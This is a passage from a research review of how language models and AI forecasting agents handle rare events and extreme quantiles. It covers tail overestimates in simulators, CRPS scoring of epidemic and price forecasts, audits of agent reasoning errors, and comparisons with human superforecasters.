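Forecasts for rare events were too high by an average of 15.1 percentage points with one question per prompt, 9.6 points with four, and 7.2 points with 50. Most of the improvement in the tail score came from adding a second question, and going from 50 to 100 questions seems to have made the score worse again.

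Part of the difference comes from a flaw in the prompt, which included two example probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03, to show the answer format. GPT-5 Mini answered 0.65 to 24.5% of the single questions but to only 1.9% of the questions in pairs, and GPT-4.1 also often repeated the examples. Without the answers of 0.65, the loss is 0.208 bits for single questions, down from 0.241, and 0.139 bits for pairs, so most of the gap remains.

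Seeing several questions together may let a model compare the events with one another. Marks and Vollberg similarly found that models rated sums of money much more proportionately when all the amounts were in one prompt. But the correlation between the forecasts and the true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65 regardless of the number of questions. The models gave lower numbers but didn't become noticeably better at judging which events were more likely.

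The strategy game gave a similar result. Lee and colleagues first ran it with one question per prompt, and 11 days later with up to 50. Lower forecasts in the second run cut the average tail loss from 0.556 to 0.332 bits but worsened the scores on mid-range and near-certain events. On 231 mid-range questions that appeared in both runs, the average forecast fell from 42% to 33%, further from the true average of 49%. The two runs also differed in the wording around the questions and, for two models, in the company hosting the model, so grouping the questions may not explain the whole change.

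The headline results come from prompts with dozens of questions, but people who use a chatbot to assess a risk usually ask about one hazard at a time, which is the condition with the largest overestimates. Listing a hazard among others would probably lower the estimate, but wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

The scoring rule named in the prompt may also have contributed to the overestimates. The city prompt told models that they would be graded by Brier score. Under that score, forecasting 5% instead of 0.1% makes almost no difference, so a model optimizing for it would gain little from being precise about small probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because the overestimates were larger in the strategy game, whose prompt named no particular score. Lee and colleagues have not tested whether naming a different score would change the forecasts.

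They also set each model to its lowest level of reasoning where they could, so the models might have forecast better with more reasoning. They tested this by giving seven models more reasoning on 200 mid-range questions from the strategy game. Five improved, but all seven still did worse than they would have by always answering 50%. The test included no tail questions, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning would reduce the overestimates of rare events.

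DeepSeek V4 Flash accidentally provides a little evidence on this, because it wrote about 13,000 tokens of reasoning for each group of strategy-game questions despite the setting. It ranked fourth on the city game's tail set and sixth on the strategy game's, better than its general capability would suggest. It still did worse than a constant forecast of 5% on both, with 0.070 bits in the city game and 0.237 in the strategy game.

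### Below one in a thousand

These experiments can't show whether models distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. One in a thousand is the smallest probability that can be measured with 1,000 replays, and the tail set runs from there to 5%. Its largest and smallest probabilities therefore differ by a factor of 50, while the two risks differ by a factor of 1,000.

Estimates near the bottom of that range are also rough. An event that occurs in exactly one replay gets a probability of 0.1%, but its true probability could be anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. A one-in-a-million event has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in any of 1,000 replays. If it does, the benchmark records its probability as one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high.

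Leaving out events that never occurred makes this worse. An event with a true probability of one in 2,000 has about a 39% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 replays. If it occurs, it enters the tail set with a recorded probability at least twice the true one. Otherwise it is one of the 826 city questions that the tail set excludes. The lowest probabilities in the tail set are therefore too high on average, which makes the models' overestimates look slightly smaller than they are.

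The 826 excluded questions are the closest thing in the data to one-in-a-million risks, but they include both events that are probably impossible and events that may be too rare to appear in 1,000 replays. For example, one of the 15 cities has no airport and nobody will build one, so a plane crash there may be impossible. Other events that never appeared in the replays could still have a probability of up to about 0.3%.

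Forecasts of catastrophes often fall in this range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard on which several leading language models estimate the chances of catastrophic events. It cites expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The smallest average overestimate in the city game was about 3.5 percentage points. Adding that to 0.3% gives 3.8%, nearly twice the experts' estimate for 2050. Nobody knows whether the errors in the city game carry over to forecasts of catastrophes, and part of the 3.5 points comes from the selection of questions. But all 24 models in the game overestimated, and combining several models would not remove an error that they all share.

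A simulator could test much smaller probabilities. Replaying ten game years in Micropolis takes about 0.11 seconds, so three million replays of one paused city would take just under four days on one processor core, or about an hour on 100 cores. In that many replays, a one-in-a-million event would occur about three times on average, and a one-in-a-thousand event about 3,000 times. The scoring would also need a probability floor well below 0.1%.

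## Forecasts of how far an epidemic or price will run

A hospital preparing for an epidemic needs to know whether one will happen and how many patients could arrive. A useful forecast therefore has to cover the range of possible patient numbers, including the rare extremes.

Suppose a model forecasts next month's flu cases in a city. Its median is 1,000, so higher and lower numbers are equally likely under the forecast. Its 90th percentile is 3,000, which leaves a 10% chance of more than 3,000 cases. This is an upper quantile, a value that the outcome should exceed only a stated share of the time. A one-in-a-thousand risk corresponds to the 99.9th percentile and a one-in-a-million risk to the 99.9999th. A model that distinguishes the two risks should give a larger number of cases for the second, and it can do this without writing a tiny probability.

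The simplest test counts how often outcomes exceed a quantile. If far more than 10% of outcomes exceed a model's 90th percentiles, those percentiles are too low. But a forecaster who answered "a billion" nine times out of ten and "zero" the tenth time would pass this test, so researchers also need a score that accounts for the distance between the quantile and the outcome.

### Scoring a whole range

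The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or lower, and y is the actual outcome, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 if the outcome was x or lower and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question about the threshold x, and the integral adds up these scores over every threshold. The result is in the units of the forecast, such as cases, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the distance between that number and the outcome.

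Adding up Brier scores across thresholds can reverse the ranking at a single threshold. Suppose 1,000 people catch the flu. One forecaster had given a 10% chance of more than 2,000 cases but had ruled out more than 3,000. Another had given a 9% chance of more than 2,000 cases and had put all of that 9% above 100,000. At the threshold of 2,000, the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0081 against 0.01. Over all the thresholds above 2,000, though, the first forecaster's scores add up to at most 10 and the second's to at least 794.

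Models usually give only a few percentiles, so researchers approximate the CRPS with a penalty for each one. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 times the distance to the outcome if the outcome is higher and 0.1 times the distance if it is lower. If a model's 90th percentile is 3,000, the penalty is 1,800 for an outcome of 5,000 and 200 for an outcome of 1,000. If its 90th percentile is 1 million, the penalty for an outcome of 1,000 is 99,900, so one such forecast can outweigh hundreds of sensible ones in an average.

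### When fast growth stops

In May 2026, researchers reported that more capable language models did worse by this score when forecasting quantities that were growing faster and faster but might suddenly stop. They tested 29 models from seven developers, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In most of the experiments, the models gave five percentiles for each forecast, from the 10th to the 90th.

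The clearest test used 50 simulated epidemics in populations of 100,000 to 1 million. Each infected person initially infected 1.5 to 4 others, so daily cases rose faster and faster. Between day 70 and day 149, an intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The models received 60 daily counts from the rising phase, with no label identifying them as epidemic data, and forecast the count 30 to 210 days ahead.

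Capable models did better on control data that rose in a straight line and then dropped. If sudden drops alone caused the problem, these models should have done worse here too, so the result points to accelerating growth as the cause.

The researchers then used real data on COVID-19 cases, measles cases in American states before the vaccine, house prices in 19 metropolitan areas and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. They also asked about quantities in the strategy game FreeCiv, such as a civilization's treasury and territory. In the table, a negative correlation means that more capable models had worse scores.

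| Forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.57 |
| Straight-line growth, temporary drop | +0.59 |
| Straight-line growth, permanent drop | +0.70 |
| COVID-19, 60 country series | −0.49 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.40 |
| Strategy game, longest period | −0.42 |

The researchers report the temporary drop inconsistently. They also give a correlation of 0.52 for it, and in one place they say there is no relationship, but none of these versions shows capable models doing worse. They also found the reversal in house prices and hyperinflation, but they consider those results only indicative because the samples are so small.

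The measles result depends partly on three models from the company Mistral, which had middling capability and some of the best scores. Without them, the correlation shrinks to −0.20 and could be due to chance. The strategy-game result is more robust: the correlation strengthened to −0.68 when the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families.

The errors came mainly from the upper quantiles. More capable models gave wider ranges, mostly by raising the top, while their 10th percentiles were calibrated about as well as those of weaker models. They seem to have detected the growth more precisely but extended it too far. On the measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, the three Mistral models had average scores of about 390 to 420 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast all had average scores above 100,000.

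Extended reasoning didn't help much when the researchers reran part of the measles test with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. At 16 weeks, the largest change was an improvement of about 22 points, on scores of 520 to 628.

### The same forecasts under another score

If the researchers had scored only yes-or-no questions, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. For the four strategy-game quantities that often fall, they used each model's percentiles to calculate the probability it gave to an above-median outcome. More capable models did better on that question by the Brier score (correlation 0.50) but worse by the CRPS on the same forecasts (correlation −0.51).

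The researchers repeated this with measles at nine thresholds, from a level that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% exceeded. At 16 weeks, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. Their CRPS can still be worse because it sums Brier scores over all thresholds, including those far above the ordinary range of outcomes, where the enormous overestimates lie. The nine tested thresholds all fall within that range. Forecasting a 10% chance of a million cases adds only 0.01 to the Brier score at each threshold between the outcome and a million, but there are hundreds of thousands of such thresholds.

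Which score matters depends on the decision. A health department that wants to know whether cases will exceed 500 would do better with the more capable models, but one that orders vaccines in proportion to the forecast's 90th percentile could waste a lot of money by following them.

### Scale and post-training

Models from different companies vary in so many ways that comparing them can't show what causes the reversal. The researchers therefore compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, two with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and two with 405 billion. At each size, one version had only learned to predict text, while the other had also gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

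Each version received a list of numbers and continued it ten times. The table shows the average CRPS 210 days ahead over 100 series of each kind, leaving out the most extreme results at both ends.

| Series | Model size | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic | 70 billion | 3,100 | 1.1 million |
| Simulated epidemic | 405 billion | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
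| Straight line | 70 billion | 6.04 | 7.25 |
| Straight line | 405 billion | 5.77 | 5.77 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. The last epidemic figure is impossible, since no simulated population exceeded a million people. It comes from continuations in which the numbers kept multiplying for months. The median for that version was much less extreme, at about 23,000, but still 34 times the median before post-training.

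Forecasts 16 days ahead showed no clear sign of the problem. Small errors in a growth rate compound, so a model's forecasts can seem accurate over two weeks but be badly wrong over seven months.

The experiment doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta hasn't released the intermediate versions. It also gave the assistant models numbers without instructions, which is an unusual way to use them. Ten continuations give a rough idea of a forecast's spread but almost no information about its one-in-a-thousand outcomes.

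### Knowing the history

An unlabelled list of numbers lacks information that a real forecaster would have. For example, someone who knows that the numbers are COVID-19 cases also knows that waves end. Naming the subject removed the reversal for COVID-19 and reduced it for measles, house prices and the simulated epidemics.

For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, although the models could recall the history. When asked what had been happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable model, got all 12 right. Some models mentioned during a forecast that the trend might break, then dropped the idea before giving their percentiles.

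This resembles the coin and dice experiments, where models could describe the correct odds but their token probabilities didn't match them. A model may explain the risks of a situation sensibly and still give a poor upper quantile.

### Upper quantiles that were too low

Lee and colleagues seem to have found the reverse in their simulated-world study. They checked how often outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles, which should happen at most 25% of the time. It happened 55.8% of the time in the strategy game at 150 turns ahead, and 82.3% of the time in historical measles data at 20 weeks ahead. The rate was above 55% at every forecast length in both. In the measles test, it was above 25% for all 28 models.

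The two measles analyses use the same number of models and the same 1,339 outbreaks, each covering one state in one season between 1928 and 1962, and their results are consistent. This table shows forecasts 16 weeks ahead. The first and last rows come from the May experiments, and the middle row comes from Lee and colleagues.

| Percentile | Outcomes that should exceed it | Outcomes that did |
|---|---|---|
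| 50th | 50% | 90% |
| 75th | 25% | 85% |
| 90th | 10% | 79% |

The 90th percentiles in the May experiments were therefore too low most of the time. In the strategy game, outcomes exceeded the 90th percentile 39% of the time, which is also too often. The more capable models raised their upper quantiles, which brought them closer to the correct rate of 10% but worsened their scores because some of the increases were enormous.

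A higher 90th percentile can increase its own penalty only when the outcome falls below it, which happened in about a fifth of the measles forecasts. The researchers attribute the losses to routine cases in which the outcome stays near the median. That explanation fits the strategy game better than measles, where nine in ten outcomes were above the median. A minority of extreme overestimates must account for most of the measles losses.

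The measles forecasts show why tail calibration depends on how large extremes are as well as how often they occur. Multiplying every upper quantile by ten would make outcomes exceed them less often but would also make the worst overestimates ten times worse.

The choice of cases affects both results. For measles, the researchers used the complete season to choose starting dates before the peak, and they kept only outbreaks that grew large enough. A health official in 1940 would not have known that the peak was still to come, so the test probably makes the forecasts look lower than they would in practice. The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation cases have the opposite bias. The researchers chose them knowing that the trend had broken, so a forecaster who expects growth to continue will nearly always look wrong. In both tests, choosing cases by their outcomes rewards the wrong forecasts, a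 problem that Lerch and colleagues describe.

Lee and colleagues also compared measles forecasts with and without a label naming the disease. On a smaller matched set, the label increased the share of outcomes above the forecast's 75th percentile from 85.5% to 91.8%. The label apparently made the models predict less growth. That would explain why it reduced the extreme overestimates in the May experiments, but it also worsened underestimation, the more common error.

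The researchers treat the upper-quantile finding as exploratory. They had first suspected that the models' lower quartiles were too high, found no general evidence of that, and noticed the upper-quantile error in a broader check. The result also varies by subject. In the strategy game at 150 turns, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile more than the expected 25% of the time for eight of nine kinds of question, but only 8.2% of the time for the number of wonders built.

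### Where the two studies disagree

The studies conflict on whether more capable models give better ranges. Lee and colleagues found that they did in all three of their simulators, with correlations of 0.82 in the city game, 0.59 in the strategy game and 0.75 for epidemics without a vaccine. In the May experiments, the correlations for the strategy game and simulated epidemics were both negative.

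The May experiments and the November study asked different questions about the strategy game, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. In the May experiments, the reversal was strongest for a civilization's treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games. For the number of technologies, which can't fall, more capable models did slightly better. In the November study, none of the 300 strategy-game questions that asked for a range covered the treasury, and 240 were about running totals that can only rise, such as technologies known or cities captured.

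The scoring also differed. Lee and colleagues replayed each game 1,000 times and divided the CRPS by a typical range for each kind of question, while the May experiments compared each forecast with a single outcome. The November prompts also included up to 20 such questions at once. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

The November study gave the models much more information about epidemics than the May experiments did. Its models received a report stating the population (5,000), the transmission rate and the length of an infection. They forecast total new infections 20 or 40 days ahead, a number that can't exceed the population. In the May experiments, the models received 60 unlabelled counts and no population figure, and they forecast up to 210 days ahead, which gave errors more time to compound.

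Even with the full report, only 7 of the 24 models did better than a standard set of epidemic equations that Lee and colleagues ran on the same information. In the strategy game, no model's ranges beat those made by adding the changes seen in other games to the current value. That method scored 0.070, while the best model scored 0.402 (lower is better).

### Ranges for ordinary news

Overly narrow ranges are also common outside epidemics and games. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the 2025 silver shortage or the number of deaths in a plane crash. The models could search older news articles and had to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. The range contained the answer 79.1% of the time for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 61.5% for the worst, DeepSeek v3.2.

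Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, the models widened their ranges each time, but by too little, so they fell further short of the target as it rose. Most models' ranges contained the answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000.

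The benchmark scores ranges on a logarithmic scale, so forecasting 1,000 when the answer is 10,000 is as large a miss as forecasting 1 million when the answer is 10 million. This suits questions about ratios and stops the largest quantities from dominating the average. It also penalizes runaway overestimates much less than the ordinary CRPS does, so a ranking of models could again depend on the choice of score.

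### Beyond the 90th percentile

The chance of exceeding a 90th percentile is one in ten, which is 100 times one in a thousand and 100,000 times one in a million. Even a perfect 90th percentile therefore gives little information about those smaller risks. The flu forecast, with a median of 1,000 cases and a 90th percentile of 3,000, is compatible with very different chances of much larger outbreaks. The middle column of this table assumes that the logarithm of the number of cases follows a bell curve. The last column assumes a power law above 3,000, in which doubling the number of cases divides the chance of exceeding it by four.

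| Chance of more cases | Bell curve on a logarithmic scale | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One in 1,000 | 14,000 | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 59,000 | 950,000 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of 16 at the one-in-a-million level, although a test of the 90th percentile could not distinguish them.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested much more extreme quantiles in *LLMs are Overconfident*. They used estimation problems from a science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers to the nearest power of ten. They asked small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for ranges with a 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% chance of containing the answer. If the remaining 0.2% is split evenly between the two ends, the top of a 99.8% range is the 99.9th percentile, which the answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding.

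The models' ranges contained the answer about equally often whatever certainty was requested. On average, the 99% ranges contained it only 65% of the time, so the models missed about 35 times as often as they should have. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models have trouble distinguishing rare events of different magnitudes. These results are the most direct evidence on extreme quantiles, though they come from small, older models estimating fixed facts.

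GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained somewhat more information. When the researchers built ranges from the probability of each possible answer, the success rates rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. But across those three levels the miss rate fell only from 15% to 10%, when it should have fallen tenfold.

Epstein and colleagues propose that success rates stay flat because a model works from only part of the range of possible outcomes each time it answers. If that part contains 65% of the probability, asking for more certainty can't raise the success rate much above 65%. If the part changes at random between answers, asking the same question many times and combining the extremes would recover the full range. They prove this under their assumptions, but estimating a one-in-a-thousand quantile this way would take at least hundreds of answers to each question.

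A correction called conformal prediction, which widens every range by an amount based on past misses, brought the success rates close to the requested levels. For a 99.8% range, the correction needs at least 499 questions with known answers, and with only 499 it depends entirely on the worst miss. A range that leaves a one-in-a-million chance at each end would need about 500,000 questions.

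## Forecasts of real events near 0% and 100%

Sets of answered forecasting questions about real events such as wars, elections and court cases usually number in the hundreds or low thousands, and none has 500,000. Researchers can still look at what happens when an AI forecaster gives an event a probability near 0% or 100%, and they can sometimes read its reasoning.

### An audit of one agent's worst forecasts

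FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, did this with Claude Opus 4.6, run as an agent that searches for and reads web pages before answering. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2). BTF-2 has 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by the end of that year. Each question comes with about 10,100 saved web pages, so researchers can test an agent later without showing it the outcome.

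The Opus agent's average Brier score was 0.131, the best of four agents that each used a single model. The published parts of that score reveal how common the events were. If b is the share of events that happened, the average is

Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − refinement

where refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't. The agent's calibration error was 0.005 and its refinement 0.073, so b(1 − b) is 0.199 and b is about 27%. (The equation also allows 73%, but most forecasting questions end in "no".) These events were far from rare.

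Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of the agent's forecasts, made up of about 5% with the worst scores and about 5% that did worst compared with a stronger forecaster that FutureSearch had built. They judged most to be high quality but found significant reasoning errors in 24. An error counted only if the agent repeated it in a second run.

FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* gives an example of the first kind of error. An agent was asked whether the United States would carry out a confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between October 15 and December 31, 2025. It gave a probability of 15%, citing Venezuela's Russian-supplied air defences, the war powers of Congress, opposition in the region and a force too small for a full invasion. These are good reasons to doubt a major attack, but a strike of any size would count, and the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone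 on December 24.

The chance of any strike is the chance of a major attack plus the chance of a minor strike without one. If these are 5% and 25%, the right answer is 30%, but a forecaster who thinks only about the major attack will say 5%. The agent did consider a covert CIA operation, but assumed that it wouldn't involve a drone strike or airstrike.

The agent made similar mistakes about Iran and Lebanon. It gave a 7% chance that international inspectors would visit any Iranian nuclear facility other than Bushehr in the last quarter of 2025, because relations with the inspectors had collapsed. But the main dispute was about the bombed enrichment sites, and inspectors had been quietly visiting undamaged facilities since August. The agent also gave a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would announce direct talks, which it interpreted as formal peace negotiations. Civilian representatives of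 the two governments then met at a United Nations base, which counted as direct talks.

FutureSearch calls this error catastrophizing. The agent estimates the probability of the worst version of an event and gives that low number for the whole category. The error could be much larger for physical hazards than in these examples. Small accidents are usually far more common than disasters, so an agent that estimates the chance of another Chernobyl when asked about any release of radiation could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Researchers could check for the error before outcomes are known by asking for the probability of the major event and of any event of that kind. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because the category includes the major event.

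### Retreating from a conclusion

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes the second kind of error, in which the agent works out an answer and then gives it too little weight. One question was whether turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election would exceed 1.3 million ballots. The primary had drawn 1.1 million, and past general elections had drawn about 1.22 times as many as the primary, which gives 1.34 million. The agent did this calculation but called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%. The actual turnout was more than 2 million.

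Some caution was reasonable, because an estimate only 3% above the threshold supports a probability just somewhat over 50%. If the ratio is unstable, turnout could be higher or lower than the estimate, which is a reason to move towards 50% but not down to 25%.

The agent also gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, although its reasoning included both the likely route and a precedent for it. The Council adopted one by that route in November. The agent gave a 10% chance of direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments, even though its reasoning included the point that escalation creates pressure to talk. President Trump called Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on November 21.

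In all three cases, caution meant favouring "no". FutureSearch compares this to the forecasters' adage that "things don't happen". This kind of caution would lower a forecast for a very rare event, while caution that moves forecasts towards 50% would raise it. So we can't tell from the word "underconfident" whether an agent's forecasts of rare events will be too high or too low. Another of FutureSearch's examples looks more like overconfidence. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% by the end of the year, and it lost about 5%.

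The table shows the penalties for these forecasts under the two scoring rules. The last two rows show the penalties for much lower forecasts when the event happens.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike in Venezuela | 15% | Yes | 0.72 | 2.7 |
| Inspections in Iran | 7% | Yes | 0.86 | 3.8 |
| Israel–Lebanon talks | 3% | Yes | 0.94 | 5.1 |
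| New York turnout | 25% | Yes | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| UN resolution | 8% | Yes | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| US–Venezuela contact | 10% | Yes | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| Fall in the peso | 85% | No | 0.72 | 2.7 |
| Any event that happens | 0.1% | Yes | 0.998 | 10.0 |
| Any event that happens | 0.0001% | Yes | 0.999998 | 19.9 |

The agent's lowest forecast in the table is 3%, which is 30 times one in a thousand. These examples show how an agent can mistake a fairly likely event for an unlikely one, but they don't show whether it can tell tiny risks apart.

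### How common the errors are

The 24 errors make up 18% of the audited forecasts and 1.7% of all 1,417, but neither figure shows how often the agent makes such errors, because the reviewers read only forecasts that had turned out badly. An agent that confuses any strike with a major attack will still get a good score whenever there is no strike, and the reviewers will not see that forecast. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the audit misses forecasts that were right for the wrong reason.

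The audit also collects good forecasts that gave a low probability to an event that then happened. Comparing them with the stronger forecaster's partly corrects for this, because it shows that a better forecast was possible without knowing the outcome. For example, the Opus agent gave a Brazilian recycling bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house. The stronger forecaster gave it 70%, because Brazil was about to host a climate summit and the government wanted an achievement to present. The bill passed. But the gap between two forecasters' scores also depends on what happened, so luck still influences which forecasts the reviewers see.

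Liptay and colleagues don't report how much each kind of error raised the average Brier score. Even if all 24 errors had received the maximum penalty of 1, they could have added only 24/1,417, or 0.017. More realistically, each error might have turned a forecast of 50% into 15% for an event that happened, which would add 0.008 in total. The gap between the agent and the stronger forecaster was 0.011 on the 1,367 questions that both answered. That gap can't be attributed to the errors, because the stronger forecaster also gained from averaging several runs and from adjusting its forecasts to past results.

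The stronger forecaster's explanations focused more on how the forecast might be wrong than the Opus agent's did. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked ten elements of good forecasting by their prominence in each explanation. Considering how the forecast might be wrong ranked in the top three in 38% of the stronger forecaster's explanations and about 10% of the Opus agent's. Doing this should help with unlikely events. However, the stronger forecaster wrote to a fixed structure, which may account for some of the difference.

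FutureSearch has since tested newer agents on a larger set of questions. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8 trailed the company's own system by 0.010 on a score that combines yes-or-no and numerical questions. We can't tell from this gap whether the newer agent makes the same mistakes.

### Level with the best human forecasters

On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Several systems' performance was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

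The institute considers the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI surpassing them. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally work in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but a comparison with teams would be a harder test for AI.

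The forecasting site Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professional team had led by 20 points.

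Metaculus calculates the difference between the teams as 100 × ln(a/b), where a and b are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question 50%, bots that scored 0.26 points lower gave it 49.87%.

Under the same formula, people and bots could disagree a thousandfold about every very small risk and still score about the same, so parity reveals little about how well bots forecast such risks. Suppose the professionals put an event at one in a million, the bots put it at one in a thousand, and it doesn't happen. The professionals gain only 0.1 points on that question. ForecastBench's score, which is based on the Brier score, would separate the two forecasts even less.

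### The lowest forecast a platform accepts

Metaculus accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so neither team could enter a probability below one in a thousand, such as one in a million.

Other parts of the setup also discourage extreme forecasts. Metaculus prompts its own bots, which run on many different models, to give their final answer in the form "Probability: ZZ%", which suggests a whole number. It also tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, so one unusually low forecast has little effect. For questions about quantities, the site rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the expected range, so, as Metaculus notes, bots are not penalized for their worst numerical forecasts.

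An agent can give a probability of one in a million on either test. ForecastBench accepts any probability from 0 to 1, and the BTF-2 prompt specifies a number between 0 and 100 with no limit on decimal places.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a market price within five points of 0% or 100%. But the benchmark gives forecasters an earlier market price for each question, so a system that repeats a price of 2% will usually score well even if it cannot estimate the event's probability itself. Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of comparisons.

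The analysis counts a forecast as copied if it is within half a percentage point of the price. This tolerance is sensible in the middle of the scale, but near zero it would count a forecast of one in a million as a copy of a price of 0.5%, which is 5,000 times as high. The human forecasts are also limited in number, since only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have been resolved. Even if all 57 had been about the same kind of rare event and none had happened, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the risk at about 5%.

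### Too few questions below 1%

BTF-2, ForecastBench and Metaculus don't report in their main results how often events happen after forecasts below 1%. The Opus agent's calibration error of 0.005 is the squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, averaged over the whole scale, so the typical gap is about 7 percentage points.

Forecasts also vary when the same question is repeated. The Opus agent answered 200 difficult questions eight times each, and for 38% of them its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. Its forecasts for rare events may vary less, but researchers would need to measure that variation before treating a difference between 0.1% and 0.2% as meaningful.

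A forecaster would need to make about 1,000 forecasts of 0.5% to expect even five of the events to happen. According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, the Good Judgment Project, the best-known forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years. Good Judgment's professional superforecasters accumulated 554 in eight years, and Metaculus has scored about 12,000 in a decade. At Metaculus's pace, collecting the three million questions needed to exclude a one-in-a-million risk would take 2,500 years.

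AI can write and answer questions much faster than people can. FutureSearch's *evals* page lists 2,015 yes-or-no questions in BTF-3, the successor to BTF-2. Even if an agent gave one in a million to all of them and none of the events happened, the true average risk could be as high as about 0.15%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million forecasts. FutureSearch says the newest models cost over $3 per forecast at their highest effort, so that many would cost more than $9 million. The questions would also have to be about largely independent events, because a thousand questions about the same war may all depend on one ceasefire.

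### People forecasting very unlikely events

People face the same shortage of evidence. Good Judgment cites the Federal Reserve's September 2025 decision as a success for human judgment. Superforecasters kept their forecast of an interest rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, so under the logarithmic score a forecast of 100% beat one of 90% by 0.15 bits, but it beat one of 99.9% by only 0.0014 bits. If the Fed had left rates alone, the penalty for a forecast of 100% would have been infinite. The outcome supports high confidence but doesn't show that certainty was justified.

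The best-known human forecasts of extreme risks come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert gave it 6%. The figures were 0.38% and 3% for extinction caused by AI, and 0.074% and 0.55% for extinction caused by nuclear war.

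The superforecasters' estimate of the nuclear risk is below one in a thousand, so skilled forecasters do give numbers this small when a question calls for them. But even after months of argument, the two groups' estimates differed roughly sevenfold on nuclear war and eightfold on AI.

Nobody can yet say which group was closer, and waiting until 2100 would hardly help. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving until then and the experts gave it 94%, so survival would raise the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only 1.05. For the nuclear war forecasts, the factor would be 1.005.

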